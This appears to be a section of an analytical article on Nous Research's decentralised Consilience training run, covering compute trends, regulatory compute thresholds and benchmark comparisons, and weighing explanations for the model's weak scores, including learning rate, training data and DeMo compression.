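Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet, including Consilience, had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The full plan was nearly 17 times the size of the actual run, so completing it immediately would have reduced the gap to about 60 times. At the run's actual pace, the plan would have taken until the summer of 2029. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and if that continued, the gap between frontier models and a finished Consilience would have widened to roughly 17,000 times by then.

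Epoch AI also found that decentralised training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, much faster than frontier training. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would, mainly because small projects would struggle to gather enough hardware. Consilience supports this doubt, since a shortage of computing power would have delayed it for years even if the training method had worked perfectly.

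The latest records also show slower growth. From INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute of the largest run rose eightfold in 16 months, or a little under fivefold a year. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate internet training would stay as far behind the frontier as it is now.

### Compute thresholds

The scale of such runs matters to governments because many proposed AI rules apply above a certain amount of training compute. Compute roughly indicates what a model can do, and regulators can estimate it before anyone tests the model.

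*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal with one of the stricter limits, would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²². The planned Consilience run was almost five times the limit. The actual run reached 29% of it and would have been monitored. Had Nous continued at the same pace, the run would have passed the limit at about 4.2 trillion tokens, around the end of March 2026.

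*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, lists one by Trager and colleagues that also sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and one by the campaign group PauseAI that sets it at 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Even a completed Consilience run would have stayed below the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds. The actual run did exceed 10²³ FLOP, which the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat as a sign that a language model is general-purpose and subject to lighter duties.

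A compute threshold is useful only if someone can add up all the compute in a run. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers to avoid attention. Training methods that need little communication make this easier. One server with eight H100 GPUs performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in 91 days, so 40 providers with one server each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and each would see only a fortieth of the run. Nous wasn't hiding its run, since it announced it and published a dashboard of its progress, but a developer who wanted to hide one could use the same methods.

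Kryś and colleagues also worry that no single participant could stop a fully decentralised run. Consilience gives little evidence on this, because Nous kept central control of the project and no other group is known to have continued training from the public checkpoint.

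## How well do the checkpoints perform, and why?

Lidin and colleagues ran the August 2025 checkpoint (7Y9v38s5), their own Covenant-72B and several other base models on seven multiple-choice tests. They gave the models no worked examples (zero-shot).

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each benchmark. ARC consists of school science questions, and its Challenge part contains the ones that simple word-matching programs got wrong. OpenBookQA questions require both elementary science facts and everyday knowledge. In PIQA, the model picks the better of two ways to do a practical task. In HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and in WinoGrande, it picks the noun that fits an ambiguous sentence. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects. LLM360 K2 is an open model that the university MBZUAI trained in a data centre.

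| | Chance | Consilience 40B | INTELLECT-1 | LLaMA-2-7B | LLM360 K2 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | | 40 billion | 10 billion | 7 billion | 65 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | | 1.2 trillion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Compute, 10²³ FLOP | | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 55.8 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 80.9 |
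| PIQA | 50 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 80.6 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| MMLU | 25 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 41.7 | 65.5 | 67.1 |

INTELLECT-1 scores higher than Consilience on all seven tests, with a quarter of the parameters and about a fifth of the compute. Only the gap on PIQA is small enough to be due to chance. LLaMA-2-7B does better still, with less than a third of Consilience's compute.

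A much smaller model comes close to Consilience. For *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model by standard methods as a baseline for their technique. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter took about one six-hundredth of Consilience's compute. The small model scored 58.4% on ARC-Easy, 32.0% on ARC-Challenge and 56.6% on WinoGrande, roughly level with Consilience. Consilience scored 7 points higher on HellaSwag and 4 points higher on PIQA. It had learned to continue everyday text fairly well, but had gained very little else from its larger size.

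Consilience's chance-level MMLU score doesn't prove that it had learned nothing about the 57 subjects. The test software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. On ARC and HellaSwag, the software compares the full text of the answers. On MMLU, it normally lists the options as A to D and compares only the letters, so a base model can have learned a fact and still fail because it hasn't learned to link an option to its letter. Consilience's ARC-Easy score shows that it had learned some science. But INTELLECT-1 and LLaMA-2-7B scored well above chance on the same MMLU test.

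Nous Research gave no benchmark scores for Consilience at the launch or when it announced its change of plan. The results from Lidin and colleagues are the only known comparison with other models.

### Can the evaluation be trusted?

Most of the Covenant-72B team worked for Covenant AI, which competed directly with Nous in decentralised training. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the Covenant-72B run, compares the first checkpoint with two decentralised runs that only approved participants could join, presumably INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. It calls Covenant's model the most powerful of its kind.

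This gave the team a reason to want low scores for Consilience, but little suggests that they biased the test. They named the exact checkpoints and software versions, so anyone with a large enough server can repeat the test. They also reported that K2 and LLaMA-2-70B beat their own model on several tests.

An honest mistake is more likely. The team ran every other model with vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. vLLM didn't support a dense model with DeepSeek-V3's attention, so they ran Consilience with Hugging Face's software instead. Both programs should give nearly the same answers if they implement the model correctly, but errors are more likely with an architecture that few people have run.

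The start token is another possible problem. Some developers put this special marker at the beginning of every training text, and their models can do worse without it. Lidin and colleagues write that they had to switch it on for K2 and INTELLECT-1, but they don't mention it for Consilience. The model may not need the marker, its software may add it automatically, or the team may have overlooked it.

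Either mistake would probably have lowered the scores on all the tests. Consilience scored too well on PIQA and HellaSwag for the setup to have been badly broken, though a subtler fault could have lowered its scores by several points. So Consilience is probably weaker than INTELLECT-1, but the size of the gap is less certain.

### An unfinished run

Stopping early explains only part of Consilience's weak performance. Nous had trained it on 6% of the planned tokens, and more training would surely have helped. But INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B did better with slightly fewer tokens, so 1.2 trillion tokens were enough for a much stronger model.

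The learning rate is a better candidate. Large updates speed up learning early in a run, but they also keep the parameters from settling, so developers usually lower the rate as training goes on. Lidin and colleagues lowered theirs to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve. Nous did not give its schedule in the architecture post. If it had planned the same curve over 20 trillion tokens, the rate after 1.2 trillion would have been

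0.1 + 0.9 × ½ × (1 + cos(0.06π)) ≈ 0.99

of its peak. The tested checkpoint may therefore come from a model that was still taking nearly its largest steps. This could matter a great deal with DeMo, which moves each parameter by a fixed amount in one direction or the other, so that the updates shrink only if the developer lowers the rate.

The Covenant run gives some support to this explanation. Late in training, the loss (the error in the model's predictions) and several other measures stopped improving. The team then applied 65% of each combined update instead of all of it, and this helped.

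Still, a high learning rate can hardly explain the whole gap. Covenant AI published its first checkpoint early in the run, when the learning rate must still have been fairly high. Covenant AI says that checkpoint already beat both earlier decentralised models on every measure.

Nous's decision to leave out annealing seems to matter less, since a model can evidently do well on these tests without it. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B just before and just after annealing. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, while the other six scores changed by less than one point and four of them fell.

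However, annealing might have helped Consilience more than it helped Covenant-72B. Covenant's learning rate had already fallen before the phase began, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of better data and a second, short decay. For Consilience, annealing would also have included the first real drop in the learning rate. Instruction data might also have taught it to answer with letters, which Covenant-72B could already do. Annealing could therefore have produced a large jump on MMLU, but a similar jump on ARC-Easy would need another cause, because that test doesn't involve answering with letters.

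### The training text

All seven tests are in English and none involves programming, so the code and foreign-language pages, roughly a quarter of Consilience's training text, did little to raise the scores. Including them can't have lowered the scores much either, because if Nous mixed the data evenly, the model still saw four fifths as much English web text as Covenant-72B did in its main phase.

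The choice of English text probably mattered more. Covenant-72B and the 2-billion-parameter model from Sarfi and colleagues both trained on DCLM, which contains instruction-like web pages. Prime Intellect used FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, for more than half of INTELLECT-1's data. When Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, it reported especially large gains on MMLU and ARC.

Consilience's scores fit this pattern. It trails INTELLECT-1 by 14 to 16 points on the two ARC tests, but by only 7 on HellaSwag and 1 on PIQA, which test understanding of everyday situations more than school knowledge. Nous Research seems to have taken the possibility seriously, since it turned to more selective datasets in later experiments.

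But the data is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. FineWeb-Edu is a little under a tenth of the size of FineWeb, so Consilience would have trained on some 75 billion tokens of educational pages, nearly twice as much text as the 2-billion-parameter model trained on in total. A model with twenty times the parameters should have learned at least as much science from those pages, even with a lot of other text mixed in.

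### Did compression damage the model?

Training over the internet does not by itself produce a weak model. Covenant-72B used about 12% less compute than K2, and scored higher on MMLU and both ARC tests and somewhat lower on the other four tests. Its participants used ordinary internet connections, and anyone with hardware equivalent to eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. The run had at least 70 different participants, and an average of 17 contributed to each update.

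The team dealt with dishonest participants by testing whether their updates were useful. A program called a validator applied a participant's update to the model and measured how much the loss fell on a small sample of text. A participant received a negative score if its update helped more on random text than on its assigned text, since it had probably copied someone else's work. This avoided the problem Nous had with comparing two honest but slightly different results.

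Covenant-72B used a different compression method, SparseLoCo, so its success doesn't show that DeMo is harmless. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps with AdamW, the standard training method for language models, then sent the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to its weights, rounded to two bits each. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were training 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges and communicated for 8.3 minutes, so they were training 82% of the time.

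The most favourable results for DeMo come from its developers. Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, once with AdamW and several times with DeMo at different levels of compression. With 8 components sent per block, the larger DeMo model scored 47% on HellaSwag, 52% on ARC-Easy and 69% on PIQA, compared with 43%, 51% and 68% for the AdamW model. DeMo fell behind on HellaSwag only at the highest compression, with one component per block, where it scored 41%.

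AdamW was at a disadvantage because Peng and colleagues took its learning rate from an earlier project instead of tuning it for these runs. In a later experiment with the smaller model, they tried eight learning rates and five values of another setting for AdamW, and DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. DeMo's lead in the first experiment may therefore have come largely from being compared with a poorly tuned AdamW.

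Sarfi and colleagues also found that DeMo produced a worse model than AdamW. They trained models with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, divided among eight workers. AdamW reached a loss of 2.69 and DeMo 2.83, so the DeMo model assigned the correct next token about 13% less probability on average. Its scores were 3.1 points lower on ARC-Easy, 3.7 on HellaSwag and 1.3 on PIQA. SparseLoCo came within 0.01 of AdamW's loss. Several of these researchers also worked on Covenant-72B and were presenting SparseLoCo as the better method, so they had less reason to get the best results from DeMo. But their result agrees with the later experiment by DeMo's own developers.

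*FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) adapted DeMo to models too large for one GPU, as Consilience was. The group, at the University of Southern Denmark, had no stake in either company. They trained T5-Small, a very small language model, on 15,000 examples from the how-to site WikiHow. AdamW gave the lowest loss, closely followed by their version of DeMo.

These tests suggest that DeMo trains somewhat worse models than well-tuned AdamW does, but the difference is far too small to explain Consilience's scores. DeMo evidently doesn't stop a small model from learning elementary science, since the one-billion-parameter DeMo models scored 51% to 55% on ARC-Easy, almost as high as Consilience, with about 1/400 of the compute.

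The loss from DeMo could be greater at Consilience's size, and none of these experiments combined the delayed updates and sign-only messages that Nous added for Psyche. A fault that appears only at scale, or only with Psyche's changes, would fit the scores, but so would a combination of a high learning rate, unselected data and a modest loss from DeMo.

### The Hermes 4.3 comparison

Nous Research compared Psyche with conventional training on Hermes 4.3, a model nearly the size of Consilience. It post-trained the model twice from the same base model, Seed-OSS, once with AdamW on a conventional cluster and once with DisTrO on 24 Psyche nodes. The Psyche run averaged 144,000 tokens a second and remained stable, and Nous reported that the Psyche version did better than the conventional one on a range of tests. Nous also released the conventional version, so outsiders can compare the two.

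This is good evidence that Psyche's software works with a large model. It is weaker evidence about quality, because Nous changed the training method along with the location and appears to have trained each version once. A small difference between the versions could come from the choice of settings or from chance.

The result also may not carry over to pretraining. Seed-OSS had already learned language, facts and reasoning before Nous post-trained it. Post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it knows, and even a training method that did nothing would have left that knowledge in place. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and has to learn everything through the compressed updates. Pretraining also takes many more steps, so small errors have more time to add up. Psyche could therefore match AdamW on Hermes 4.3 and still have fallen behind on Consilience.

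### Nous's case against benchmarks

As far as is known, Nous Research has not publicly responded to the Covenant results, but it said at the launch that it wanted a model of human writing in general, not high scores. In the Hermes 4.3 announcement, it also called standard mathematics and coding benchmarks "easily gamed".

This is a reasonable defence of some of the low scores. Developers who select educational pages and add instruction data give their models practice with the kind of question in ARC and MMLU. Consilience had much less of this practice, and the seven tests did not measure its other languages, its code or the variety of its writing.

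Nous's argument is a poor defence of the HellaSwag score. Choosing a likely continuation is close to what every base model learns to do in pretraining, and LLaMA-2-7B beat Consilience by 12.5 points with far less compute. WinoGrande doesn't depend on school knowledge either, and Consilience scored only 7 points above chance on it. Nous could have supported its case by, for example, comparing how well Consilience and a model trained on selected data predict unseen fiction, forum posts or text in other languages, but it published no such comparison.
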